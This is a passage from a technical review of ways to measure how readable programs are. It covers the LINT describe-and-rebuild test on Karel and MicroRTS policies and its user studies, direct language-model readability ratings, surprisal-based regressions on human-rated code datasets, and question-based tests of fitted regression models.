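The order is again as predicted, and only the last difference, between the two padded versions on Karel's return gap, is within the margin of error. The scores themselves are less encouraging. On average, the program rebuilt from an unpadded MicroRTS policy chose the original's action in 72.1% of states, about as often as the random pairs in the original paper agreed. The preprint doesn't compare random pairs, and its policies are a different sample, but they came from the same search method and the same map. So the typical rebuilt program may be no more like its original than another policy found by the same method and chosen at random. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a return gap of 0.880 is equivalent to the two policies having opposite results in 44% of matches.

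Two of the five Karel programs scored 0.932 and 0.626, and the other three scored below 0.05, so the average of 0.327 doesn't represent any of them. The Karel test is in effect a test on two programs, because the three low scores could barely fall and the first two programs must account for more than nine-tenths of the drop in the average from 0.327 to 0.088.

All of these experiments assume that people find the padded programs harder, which nobody had checked when the original paper appeared. They also change two things at once, because padding makes a program both longer and more confusing. A longer program gives both models more chances to make mistakes, whatever the added lines contain.

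In LINT's favour, a longer program doesn't necessarily score lower. The behaviour metric ignores code that does nothing, so an explainer that recognised the padding could leave it out of the description without lowering the score. The falling scores therefore mean that the padding misled GPT-4 at some point. The prompts may have made this more likely. For MicroRTS, they include a request for numbers, so an explainer might mention an order to train ten Heavy units but omit the condition that makes the order impossible. The reconstructor would then write an order that can run. Bashir and colleagues didn't pad any programs to the same length with useful instructions, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from length alone.

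### The two user studies

To compare the scores with human judgments, Bashir and colleagues recruited readers through the mailing lists of computing science departments in two countries. Sixty people from one department read MicroRTS policies, and 33 from the other read Karel policies. The average age was about 23 in both groups. On a scale of programming experience from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), the MicroRTS readers averaged 1.78 and the Karel readers 2.68. The less experienced group also read the more unusual language, so differences between the two games may partly be differences between the two groups.

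For each program, participants first rated how interpretable it was, from 1 to 5. They then saw several videos of a robot or a match and picked the one that best showed what the program does. Because the rating came first, the videos couldn't influence it. The researchers shuffled the order of the programs in case participants improved as they went along.

The Karel readers judged the five policies from the padding test, without the padding. The MicroRTS readers judged two of the 20 synthesised policies and a padded version of each. The last column in the table shows GPT-4's direct ratings of the same programs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

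| Program | Lines | LINT (action) | Mean rating, 1 to 5 | Share who chose the right video | GPT-4's direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karel: StairClimber | 5 | 0.932 | 4.25 | 75% | 0.82 |
| Karel: Maze | 7 | 0.626 | 4.03 | 69% | 0.58 |
| Karel: TopOff | 14 | 0.046 | 3.09 | 31% | 0.72 |
| Karel: FourCorners | 12 | 0.012 | 2.94 | 56% | 0.66 |
| Karel: Seeder | 12 | 0.016 | 2.53 | 66% | 0.73 |
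| MicroRTS: policy 1 | 11 | 0.754 | 3.90 | 56% | 0.39 |
| MicroRTS: policy 2 | 11 | 0.835 | 3.90 | 59% | 0.68 |
| MicroRTS: policy 1, padded | 23 | 0.712 | 3.40 | 49% | 0.64 |
| MicroRTS: policy 2, padded | 23 | 0.695 | 3.19 | 40% | 0.75 |

Bashir and colleagues don't report how many videos each question offered, so we don't know how often guessing would succeed. The rate would be 25% with four videos and 33% with three. If there were three, the 31% for TopOff would mean that readers had learned nothing useful from the program. Readers still rated TopOff just above the middle of the scale, and higher than two programs for which far more people found the right video. Scalabrino and colleagues found the same mismatch in Java methods that readers wrongly believed they had understood.

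The ratings support the assumption behind the padding tests. Padding lowered the mean rating by half a point for one MicroRTS policy and by 0.7 for the other, and both drops were statistically significant. The evidence that padding affected understanding is weaker. Fewer people chose the right video for the padded versions, but no two of the four programs differed significantly. LINT scores also fell for both policies, but the drop for policy 1 was only 0.042, which is smaller than the margin of error on either of its scores (0.052 and 0.071).

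LINT scores tended to rise with the human results in both games. Their Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.447 for Karel and 0.278 for MicroRTS. Each video answer was either right or wrong, so the researchers compared those answers with LINT scores using the point-biserial correlation, which was 0.204 for Karel and 0.126 for MicroRTS.

These figures look weak, but that is largely because of how the researchers computed them. A program has one LINT score, which they paired with every participant's answer about that program. Because people disagree about the same program, no single score can match all their answers. Even a score that equalled people's average verdict on every program would correlate imperfectly with the individual answers. The best it could do is the square root of the share of the variation that lies between programs rather than between people. For Karel's video answers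 that share is about 9.7%, so the ceiling is √0.097, or 0.31. The same calculation for the other results, using the published averages and margins of error, gives these rough ceilings:

| Human result | Correlation with LINT | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Karel, ratings | 0.447 | about 0.56 |
| Karel, video answers | 0.204 | about 0.31 |
| MicroRTS, ratings | 0.278 | about 0.34 |
| MicroRTS, video answers | 0.126 | about 0.15 |

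LINT came fairly close to the ceiling, the best possible result, in both games. The ceilings also support Bashir and colleagues' explanation that the MicroRTS figures were lower because people found those four programs too similar for any score to correlate strongly with their answers.

### Many readers, few programs

Bashir and colleagues report that all four correlations are statistically significant. Their tests treat every answer as a separate observation, giving about 160 observations for Karel and 250 for MicroRTS. A significant result means that the link between LINT scores and answers, for these particular programs, is unlikely to be an accident of which students took part. But anyone who wants to use LINT needs to know whether it will score a new program correctly, and for that purpose the sample is only five programs in one study and four in the other. Recruiting more students would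 not enlarge that sample.

The alternative is to give each program one rank and compare the rankings. For Karel they are:

| Program | LINT | Ratings | Video answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maze | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TopOff | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Seeder | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| FourCorners | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The squared rank differences from the ratings add up to 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24), or 0.9. The squared differences from the video answers add up to 6, which gives a correlation of 0.7.

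With only five programs, neither a correlation of 0.9 with the human ranking nor one of 0.7 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five programs can be put in 120 different orders. Five of those orders have a correlation of 0.9 or more with the human ranking: the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. Another five have a correlation of −0.9 or less. A score unrelated to readability would therefore produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, in 10 cases out of 120, or about 8% of the time. For 0.7, the figure is 28 out of 120, or 23%.

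With five programs, only a perfect match could have met the usual 5% significance threshold, and with four, no result could. LINT put the four MicroRTS programs in exactly the same order as the video answers did, but a random order would match or exactly reverse that order 8% of the time (2 of 24 possible orders). The four programs are also just two programs and their padded versions, so the result is mainly evidence about padding.

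How many programs would be enough depends on how strong the true correlation is. A standard formula for the number needed to detect a correlation r is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3,

where 1.96 stands for the 5% standard, 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. If r is 0.5, n is 29. (For rankings it is slightly higher.) If r is only 0.3, n is 85. The researchers could have reached the first figure without recruiting anyone else. Sixty people who read four programs each produce 240 readings, which is enough for eight readings of each of 30 programs.

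Bashir and colleagues also compared groups of Karel programs. They classed StairClimber and Maze as more interpretable and the other three as less, and found significant differences between the groups in both ratings and video answers. LINT separates the same groups, with averages of 0.779 and 0.024. This is the clearest success in the user studies, but the comparison rests on only five programs, and the preprint doesn't make clear whether the researchers chose the groups before seeing the results.

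The researchers acknowledge that LINT can't separate programs that people find similarly readable. Readers rated FourCorners significantly higher than Seeder (2.94 against 2.53), but the two programs' LINT scores are practically the same and in the wrong order. They reply that such a small gap probably doesn't matter in practice. The human ranking of near-ties may itself be unstable, they add, and could change with more participants or participants from a different background, so it would be unreasonable to expect a score to settle it.

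That is a fair defence of LINT's handling of near-ties, but it doesn't cover the opposite case, in which people do about equally well on two programs with very different LINT scores. For Maze, 69% of readers chose the right video, and for Seeder 66% did, although the LINT scores were 0.626 and 0.016. Bashir and colleagues suspect that the Seeder question was too easy, because a few participants told them that they could rule out some of the videos at once. If so, the answers to that question are weak evidence of whether people understood the program, and one of only five points of comparison is unreliable.

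Near-ties also matter for choosing the most readable of several candidate programs to show a user, which is one of the uses the researchers have in mind. Candidates from the same search for the same task will often be nearly tied.

### FourCorners

The lowest score in the table, 0.012, belongs to a program that people placed near the middle of the scale and that 56% of them matched with the right video. The task is to put a marker in each corner of an empty 12-by-12 grid, starting somewhere in the bottom row. This is the program in words:

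```
1   if the cell to the left is free:
2       while the cell to the left is free:
3           step forward
4           if the cell to the right is free:
5               turn left
6               step forward
7               turn left
8               turn left
9               step forward
10              put down a marker
11          while the cell in front is free:
12              step forward
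```

If the robot starts facing right, with the bottom wall on its right-hand side, it walks to the bottom-right corner and returns to line 2. The cell to its left is free, so at line 3 it tries to step forward into the wall. If stepping into a wall does nothing, the robot will try the same step forever and never put down a marker. The program doesn't mark any corner from the other starting directions either, whichever cell in the bottom row the robot starts from.

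But suppose that the robot turns round when it walks into a wall. At line 3 it would then face back along the bottom row, with the free cell above it on its right, so it would go on to line 5. It turns left to face the bottom wall, walks into it and turns round. Two more left turns point it at the bottom wall again, and it walks into the wall and turns round as before. It then puts down a marker in the corner, facing up. Lines 11 and 12 take it up the side of the grid to the next corner, where the same thing happens, so the program that looked useless completes the whole task.

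Bashir and colleagues don't say what happens when the robot walks into a wall, and the grammar and prompts they print contain no rule for it. Since the search selected this program for the reward it earned, the simulator probably has a rule like the second one. If so, GPT-4 had to describe the robot's behaviour without knowing the rule that almost all of it depends on. The participants may have learned the rule from the tutorial, or they may have recognised going from corner to corner as the obvious way to do the task.

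Even so, misunderstanding alone can hardly explain a score of 0.012. Karel has five actions, so a program that picked one at random would agree with the original about 20% of the time. All three low-scoring programs score far below this. Rebuilt programs that stop almost at once, or that don't run because of a misplaced bracket, would produce scores this low. Bashir and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If it happened often, the low scores partly reflect GPT-4's trouble with Karel's notation, which human readers never had to write.

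A correlation doesn't reveal this problem, because it measures only whether the scores rise and fall with people's judgments. People rated FourCorners slightly below 3 out of 5, but its LINT score is close to those of the unreadable C programs. A LINT score close to 0 is therefore not evidence that people can't read a program.

### Direct ratings and line counts as rivals

Asking a language model for a score directly is simpler than the describe-and-rebuild test, so Bashir and colleagues gave GPT-4 the description of the programming language and all the programs from one study in a single prompt. They asked it to score each program between 0 and 1 for clarity of logic, simplicity, readability and how clearly one can understand its behaviour. As with LINT, they averaged five attempts.

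These direct ratings were almost uncorrelated with the human ratings (Spearman correlations of 0.02 for Karel and −0.16 for MicroRTS) and with the video answers (−0.03 and −0.07). GPT-4 gave the maze program the lowest score of the five Karel programs, although people rated it second highest. It gave the highest score among the four MicroRTS programs to a padded one, and it scored the padded version above the original in both pairs.

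Bashir and colleagues conclude that LINT works because it goes through a description. The same model produced both sets of scores, which makes the contrast striking. But they tried only one prompt, in which GPT-4 rated the programs side by side, and the small number of programs limits this comparison as much as the other one. Tests of direct ratings on larger sets of altered code, which the next section covers, are better evidence of whether such ratings can work.

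The researchers also considered counts of lines, loops and conditions, and rejected them all. But their case against line counts rests on the C programs, which no reader rated. Among the nine policy programs that people did read, the shorter ones came out as more readable, and this simple rule does about as well as LINT. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the human results, worked out from the published averages with one rank per program:

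| Score | Karel ratings | Karel video answers | MicroRTS ratings | MicroRTS video answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINT | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Fewer lines | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4's direct rating | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.40 |

LINT agrees with people better than the line count does on Karel's ratings, but worse on Karel's video answers. With so few programs, neither difference means much. LINT may have agreed with people because long programs are hard both for people to read and for GPT-4 to rebuild, and the user studies can't rule this out. If so, counting lines would give the same answer for free. A fair test would need policies of equal length that differ in clarity. LINT clearly beats the line count only on the C contest entries, which are very unlike anything a policy search produces.

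### One model, and no published repeat

All of these results come from GPT-4. In her thesis, Bashir listed a user study and trials with other models as next steps. The preprint includes a user study, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with a newer model.

The preprint does not seem to have passed peer review either. Bashir listed it on a CV as under review for ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and later gave the venue as IJCAI 2025, a general AI conference. In June 2026, Bashir still listed it as under review but named no venue. The original paper appeared at a workshop on interpretable policies at the 2024 Reinforcement Learning Conference.

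Repeating the test with a current model could change the results considerably, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Allamanis and colleagues found that scores of this kind rise steeply with a model's programming ability. If a model handled Karel's brackets correctly, Seeder, TopOff and FourCorners might score well above 0, and the model might describe padded code correctly more often. That would remove some errors unrelated to readability, but it could also remove the differences between programs that the score depends on. If a model rebuilt all nine programs perfectly, they would all score 1.0, even though people's ratings of them ranged from 2.5 to 4.3.

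## Asking a model to rate the code

The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to ask it how readable some code is. Bashir and colleagues had little success with this on their nine policy programs. But software engineers have tested it on far more code, written in ordinary programming languages and already rated by people. Their latest results date from October 2026.

### The prompt

A prompt for a direct rating usually gives the model a role, some criteria, a scale and a format for the answer. Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, compared 64 such prompts. All of them request a score from 0 (unreadable) to 20 (highly readable) and a short explanation. Half of them list six criteria for the model to apply, which for ordinary code come from an earlier study of what developers care about:

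| Criterion | Counts in favour | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Separate jobs are in separate places | Jobs are tangled together |
| Nesting | The code is mostly flat | Blocks sit deep inside other blocks |
| Goal | A reader can tell what the code is for | The purpose is ambiguous |
| Length | The code is as short as the job allows | The code is longer than necessary |
| Actions per line | One | Several |
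| Reading flow | The logic runs naturally from top to bottom | The order is confusing |

The prompt doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so the rating depends on how the model weighs deep nesting against a clear purpose.

Researchers usually ask the model for a rating several times and take the mean. To compare the result with human ratings from 1 to 5, they convert the scale. If 0 becomes 1 and 20 becomes 5, a rating of 15 becomes 4.

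### Ratings that run high

Ouédraogo and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, large models from Mistral and DeepSeek, and six small ones with roughly four to seven billion parameters. The models rated 656 snippets of code in Java, Python and CUDA, an extension of C++ for programming graphics processors. The researchers collected more than 1.4 million ratings by varying the prompt and the randomness of the models' output.

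The models rated 65% of the code as readable, while people rated only 44% as readable and more often chose the middle of the scale. The gap was widest for CUDA, where the models rated 49% as readable and people 16%.

The models also ranked the snippets poorly, which generous ratings alone wouldn't cause. A model that rated every snippet exactly one point too high would have a mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between its ratings and people's) of 1 but still put the snippets in the right order. With prompts that listed only general criteria, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.25 for Java and about 0 for both Python and CUDA. These figures pool all ten models, so the best of them may have done better.

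More elaborate prompts didn't help. The table gives the mean rating and mean absolute error, both on a 1-to-5 scale, for each of the four prompt styles.

| Style | What the prompt adds to the criteria and the code | Mean rating | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 3.57 | 0.89 |
| Chain-of-thought | An instruction to reason step by step before giving a score | 3.70 | 0.93 |
| Tree-of-thought | An instruction to simulate three reviewers who agree on a score | 3.92 | 1.04 |
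| Few-shot | Examples of code with ratings | 3.86 | 1.08 |

The models already rated code too highly, so a style that raised the ratings further tended to increase the error. Telling the model to act as a student or a senior engineer made almost no difference. The four large models had smaller errors on average than the six small ones (0.64 against 0.75), although GPT-4o, at 0.71, was only slightly more accurate than most of the small ones.

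Ouédraogo and colleagues also argue for what they call developer-guided prompts. These list the six criteria in the first table, whereas generic prompts list naming, structure, indentation, comments, complexity and clarity. A guided prompt can also use the successful plain zero-shot style, since "zero-shot" means that the prompt adds no examples or reasoning steps.

The paper concludes that guided prompts make scores more accurate and more stable, but its own results conflict with this. Overall, the error was slightly higher with guided prompts (0.996 against 0.983). It fell only for Java unit tests, from 0.882 to 0.835, and the prompts for those tests had their own six criteria, such as whether each test has a clear purpose. The spread between different models' ratings of the same snippet also grew by about 70% overall and doubled for unit tests.

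Guided prompts clearly changed the explanations. For ordinary Java code, the share of explanations that mentioned the code's goal rose from 7% to 70%. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because the prompt had told the model to consider the goal.

### Potatoes for variables

With generic prompts, 82% of the points in the models' explanations were about the surface of the code (comments, names, indentation and structure). But an explanation may not reflect what determined the score. A better test is to edit the names or comments and see whether the score changes.

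In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) asked nine models to rate 12 Java classes from 0 to 100, repeating each rating ten times. When they removed the comments, the average score fell in about 40 of the 108 combinations of model and class, rose in nine and stayed the same in the rest. Comments made up 63% of the lines in one class, yet seven of the nine models gave it the same score without them.

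Names mattered much more. Starting again from the original code, Simões and Venson renamed variables and methods after vegetables and herbs, such as potato and parsley. Scores fell, as they should, in 96 of the 108 combinations and never rose, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the model. For a class that computes summary statistics, the score from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 78%, while the score from the small Llama 3.1 8B fell by only 8%.

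The study can't show which of them was closer to the truth, because it compared the models with a readability classifier rather than with people. Scalabrino and others built the classifier from measured features of code. The vegetable names hardly changed its scores for most classes, because it checks for dictionary words and consistent naming, and the vegetable names meet both criteria.

Repeated runs seldom differed. The ten runs produced more than one score in only 47 of the 432 combinations of model, class and code version (about 11%), and Gemini 2.0 Pro accounted for 18 of those 47. Part of this consistency may come from coarse scoring. The most common drop after comments were removed was 11.8%, which matches a fall from 85 to 75, so the models seem to have given mostly round scores. A model that gives 85 to most decent code will be very consistent, but it won't distinguish between many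 programs.

### Measuring surprise instead of asking for a score

A language model can also provide evidence about readability without giving an opinion. It processes code as tokens, which are words, symbols or parts of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of the token that actually comes next is

s = −log₂ p(token given what precedes it),

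measured in bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Suppose a method adds up prices, and the next token is the name of the variable that will hold the sum. If the model gives "total" a probability of 1/4, that name has a surprisal of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. If it gives "potato" a probability of 1/4,096, the surprisal is 12 bits. Longer names tend to have higher surprisal because they contain more tokens, so it helps to divide by the number of characters. This gives 2/5 = 0.4 bits per character for "total" and 12/6 = 2 for "potato".

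Averaging surprisal over a whole program doesn't work well. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, cite earlier work in which such an average predicted experts' judgments less well than a count of lines did. They therefore measured surprisal separately for different parts of the code and combined the results with other measurements, 11 in all:

| Kind of measurement | Feature |
|---|---|
| Count | Operators per line |
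| Count | Comparisons per line |
| Count | Calculations and comparisons, relative to values written directly in the code |
| Count | Length of the longest line |
| Similarity of meaning | Number of distinct groups among assignments, operations and control statements |
| Similarity of meaning | How widely the names scatter in meaning |
| Surprisal | Average for the most surprising fifth of the written-in values |
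| Surprisal | Average for the first token of each name |
| Surprisal | Average for the values that the code assigns to variables |
| Surprisal | How much declarations differ from one another in surprisal |
| Surprisal | How far the surprisal of short names falls when the model sees 256 preceding tokens instead of 32 |

The last feature picks out names such as "p" that readers can understand only if they remember code from much earlier. For the two features about meaning, a second type of model turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists.

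A regression then finds the weights for these features that best reproduce human ratings, and a program's score is the weighted sum. All 11 weights were negative for each of the 15 combinations of small models that Wang and Barr used to measure the features, so more of any feature lowers the score.

### Ranking 1,100 samples

Wang and Barr tested their regression on 1,100 human-rated code samples from six datasets. They compared it with direct ratings from two current models, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models received a zero-shot prompt with the six criteria from Ouédraogo and colleagues and rated every sample three times. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. For each dataset, the regression's weights come from the other five. The last column gives the correlations for a simple baseline that ranks code by its number of statements and declarations, fewest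 first.

| Dataset | What people rated | GPT-6.1 Sol | Regression | Fewest statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBJP | 17 Java programs, two raters | 0.759 | 0.869 | 0.590 |
| Buse | 100 Java snippets of three statements, about 120 raters | 0.206 | 0.674 | 0.136 |
| Scalabrino | 200 Java methods, nine raters | 0.489 | 0.560 | 0.359 |
| Dorn | 360 snippets in Java, Python and CUDA, over 5,000 raters in all | 0.521 | 0.552 | 0.229 |
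| Schnappinger | 304 Java classes, expert raters | 0.646 | 0.633 | 0.571 |
| JetBrains | 119 Java snippets, 11 to 31 votes each | 0.604 | 0.540 | 0.279 |
| Average | | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.361 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.513. The regression averaged 0.631 when Wang and Barr instead fitted it to 90% of every dataset and tested it on the rest.

GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings beat the count of statements on every dataset, so a current model's direct ratings reflect more than a preference for short code. But its performance varied widely, and was best on the 17 MBJP programs. Another language model had written these programs, with instructions to make some readable and others unreadable. This contrast is easy to spot, and 17 programs are too few for a precise estimate.

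The figure for the Dorn dataset may also overstate the model's ability. People rated CUDA code much lower than Python code, so a model could do fairly well by telling the languages apart, even if it couldn't rank two Python snippets. Ouédraogo and colleagues removed this advantage by calculating correlations within each language, and found correlations close to 0 for Python and CUDA. The two studies therefore don't show how much of the difference between their results comes from better models.

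The regression's lead of about 0.1 is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from Buse and MBJP. On the other four datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol averages 0.565 and the regression 0.571, and each is ahead on two. The regression also benefited from human ratings, which GPT-6.1 Sol did not receive. Wang and Barr chose the 11 features from 228 candidates by how well they predicted human ratings on all six datasets. Leaving a dataset out when setting the weights doesn't remove this advantage, because that dataset's ratings had already influenced the choice of features. Wang and Barr acknowledge this limitation.

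Direct ratings might also improve with a different set-up. GPT-6.1 Sol ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Wang and Barr used a zero-shot prompt because it had the smallest error in the earlier study, but a small error doesn't guarantee a good ranking, so another prompt might have worked better.

A simple formula from 2011 uses only the number of lines, the total amount of code and the code's irregularity. It still averaged 0.528, almost as high as GPT-6.1 Sol, though much of that average comes from the Buse snippets, which its creators used to develop it. In the regression, the four plain counts contribute most. Removing them lowers the average from 0.631 to 0.455, while removing the five surprisal features lowers it to 0.541.

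### Three statements about a menu

To show where direct ratings go wrong, Wang and Barr discuss snippet 66 from the Buse dataset. In words, it reads:

```
1  in the program table, change the selection to (row, 0, false, false)
2  p = the program in column 1 of that row
3  menu = the context menu that the plugin manager creates for p
```

People gave the snippet 2.6 out of 5 on average, which put it below about 85% of the dataset. GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 17, and each rating put it above about 85% of the dataset.

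GPT-6.1 Sol's explanation mentioned the uninformative name "p", the bare column numbers, the unexplained true-or-false values and the long chain of calls in the last statement, but the model then gave a high score.

The six criteria partly explain this. The snippet is short and flat, each statement has one main job, and the order is natural. But almost every snippet in the Buse dataset has these qualities, because each consists of three simple statements. Criteria suited to whole functions do little to tell such snippets apart, and none of the six covers names. This may be why GPT-6.1 Sol's correlation on the Buse dataset was only 0.206. If so, the low figure is partly due to the prompt, and a generic prompt, which does mention names, might have done better.

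The regression gave the snippet 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to its human rank of 0.152. The largest deduction was for the number of operators per line, and the next largest was for surprising values. These deductions show how the formula reached its result, but people may have disliked the snippet for other reasons, perhaps because they had never seen the plugin library.

### Damage is easier to notice

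Wang and Barr also tested whether scores fall when code gets worse. They took 100 Java classes and 100 Python classes from well-known open-source projects and damaged each in up to 13 ways, one at a time. They counted how often the damaged version scored lower than the original. The table gives the results for five of the changes and for all 13 together.

| Change | GPT-6.1 Sol, Java | GPT-6.1 Sol, Python | Regression, Java | Regression, Python |
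|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the comments | 91.1% | 88.1% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Give things misleading names | 100% | 97.9% | 96.9% | 85.4% |
| Insert branches that never run | 100% | 100% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Write whole numbers in hexadecimal (255 as 0xff) | 42.1% | 53.3% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Remove a variable and put its value where the code used it | 64.7% | 71.4% | 70.6% | 67.9% |
| All 13 changes | 95.5% | 92.7% | 93.8% | 87.6% |

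The direct ratings failed most clearly on hexadecimal numbers. Changing numbers to hexadecimal may affect only a few characters in a long class, so a rating out of 20 can easily stay the same, which counts as a miss. The regression has a feature for surprising values, so its score nearly always changed. These classes were not used to select the features or set the weights, so this is a fairer test of the regression than the human-rated datasets.

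Wang and Barr report no human ratings of the damaged code. It is safe to assume that most of the changes make the code harder for people to read. But some programmers would consider it an improvement to remove a variable that the code uses only once, so a model that lowers its score in only two-thirds of such cases may not be making a mistake.

The same model, with the same prompt, noticed damage more than nine times in ten but ranked ordinary code with an average correlation of only 0.537. Noticing damage is easier because the two versions differ by only one change, and the model just has to score the damaged one lower. To rank unrelated programs as people would, it has to weigh the long lines in one against the poor names in another. With the vegetable names, for example, nearly every rating fell, but the models disagreed widely about how far.

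The padding experiments of Bashir and colleagues showed that LINT scores fall when someone adds useless code to a policy. This tests whether LINT can detect damage, and is only weak evidence that it can rank unaltered policies. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct ratings would get almost full marks on a similar test with Java and Python code, but they are still only moderately good at ranking.

### How reliable are the human ratings?

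People who rate code often disagree with each other, and even with themselves. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) shows a Buse snippet that some people rated 1 out of 5 and others rated 5. The snippet is a few lines of unindented code with names like "xsp". Vitale and colleagues suggest that some raters liked its brevity, while others disliked the missing indentation or the names.

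The researchers also checked by hand for self-contradictions, where one person rated two snippets in a way that nothing in the code could explain. About 32% of the ratings in the Buse dataset and 23% of those in the Scalabrino dataset might involve one. These figures are uncertain because the researchers had to decide what counted as a good reason for a rating, and the rater may have had a reason they didn't think of.

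As in the LINT user studies, inconsistent ratings limit the correlation that any score can reach, but averaging over more raters raises the ceiling. If two people's ratings of the same code correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k people is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

and the highest correlation that a score can be expected to reach with that average is roughly the square root of this. Suppose r is 0.3. The ceiling for predicting a single person's ratings is then 0.55. For an average over nine people, as in the Scalabrino dataset, it is 0.89, and for an average over 120 it is 0.99.

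Noise in individual ratings therefore can't explain GPT-6.1 Sol's poor result on the Buse dataset, where each snippet has about 120 ratings. The regression reached 0.674 and the 2011 formula reached 0.751, so those ratings are predictable. Noise matters more for the Scalabrino dataset, and most when the goal is to predict what one particular reader will think.

Vitale and colleagues tried to predict whether a particular person would label code readable, neutral or unreadable. Models that give everybody the same verdict matched individual people's labels only 64% of the time on one dataset and 47% on the other. The researchers then gave GPT-4o a few of a person's ratings as examples, hoping it would learn that person's taste, but it did worse than the classifier by Scalabrino and others. They suspect this is partly due to contradictions in people's ratings, since a few examples are a poor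 guide to someone's taste if a quarter of them are inconsistent.

Averaging the scores doesn't remove a bias that most raters share, such as a dislike of unfamiliar libraries. All the human scores in these datasets are also impressions, and none of them measures whether the raters understood the code.

### What carries over to policy programs

None of these studies included a policy program, and such programs lack much of what the models reacted to. Karel programs have no comments or variables. The MicroRTS policies in the earlier sections have a loop variable called "u" and otherwise use the language's fixed vocabulary. Neither language has a real equivalent of replacing good names with the names of vegetables, the change that moved the ratings most in Simões and Venson's study. Of the six criteria in the prompt, nesting, length, goal and reading flow still apply, but nobody has checked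 whether they match what people find hard about a policy.

The regression would transfer less well to Karel, because five of its 11 features measure names, declarations or assignments, which Karel programs lack. Surprisal also changes meaning in an unfamiliar language. A small model that has rarely seen Karel's notation may assign a low probability to clear code. Putting a description of the language or other Karel programs before the code might correct for this, but Wang and Barr worked only with mainstream languages.

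Surprisal might still help find the oddities that a search algorithm leaves behind. In the Karel policy that tells the robot to step forward ten times, a model that knew the language would probably give the number ten a low probability. That would draw attention to the line but wouldn't show whether it affects what the robot does.

CUDA is the closest thing to a specialised language in these datasets, which is why Ouédraogo and colleagues included it. Their models' ratings exceeded people's by more for CUDA than for any other language, and didn't correlate with people's at all. The researchers warn that their findings may not extend to domain-specific languages. A model also has less prior knowledge to draw on when it rates a MicroRTS policy, because MicroRTS's language is far less well documented than CUDA.

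Current models may do better. GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its rating every time Wang and Barr inserted a branch that never runs, while GPT-4 had rated both padded MicroRTS policies above the originals. The improvement could come from the newer model, the more familiar languages or the way the researchers asked, since GPT-4 rated all the programs in one prompt. Having GPT-6.1 Sol rate each of the nine policy programs three times, one per prompt, would take only 27 prompts. If it still preferred the padded versions, the unfamiliar language would be the likely cause.

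Even a model that predicted people's ratings of policies perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. For example, it would rate the Karel policy TopOff as fairly readable, although most people who read it couldn't pick out the right video.

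## Asking a model what the program will do

A reader who finds a policy clear may still be wrong about what the robot will do next. One way to check is to describe a situation and ask the reader what the robot will do, as in a question test. Grading the answers doesn't require anyone's opinion, because a computer can run the program to get the correct ones.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) built the most developed test of this kind, in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, for regression models rather than policies. A regression model predicts a number from a row of a table, such as a house's price from its size and age. The researchers wanted models that an AI agent could read while analysing data, and needed a way to score them without running human experiments.

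### Two hundred questions about fitted models

Each question takes five steps:

1. Generate artificial data from a known formula. In the paper's example, this is y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus random noise, with a third input, x₂, that has no effect.
2. Fit a model to the data. Ridge regression, which gives each input a weight and penalises large weights, arrives at y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.
3. Print the fitted model as text. For ridge regression, this is the equation and a few details, such as the strength of the penalty.
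4. Give a language model only this text and a question, such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0.
5. Compare the reply with the correct answer, here 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97, and allow for a small numerical error.

The reply either passes or fails, and the fitted model's score is the share of questions that the language model gets right. GPT-4o did the answering in most of the experiments. There are 200 questions of six kinds:

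| Kind | What the reader has to do | Development | Held out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Say which inputs matter most, or not at all | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Point simulation | Predict the output for given inputs | 17 | 26 | 43 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Say how the output changes when an input changes | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Find an input that gives a stated output | 2 | 26 | 28 |
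| Structural understanding | Describe the model as a whole, such as where its output is highest | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Complex function simulation | Predict outputs for data with thresholds, curves or interactions | 10 | 27 | 37 |

The researchers used the 43 development questions while designing new models and kept the other 157 for testing those models. They describe the split as random, but the held-out set has 26 or 27 questions of each kind, which a random split would be very unlikely to produce. They probably wrote the held-out questions as a separate batch.

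In the paper's illustration, GPT-4o answers three questions about the ridge model correctly but fails the fourth, an inverse question in which it has to find the value of x₀ that makes the ridge model predict 8.50 when the other inputs are 0. Singh and colleagues explain that the equation contains the necessary information but doesn't make the inverse problem easy, whereas a decision tree shows its possible outputs at the ends of its branches.

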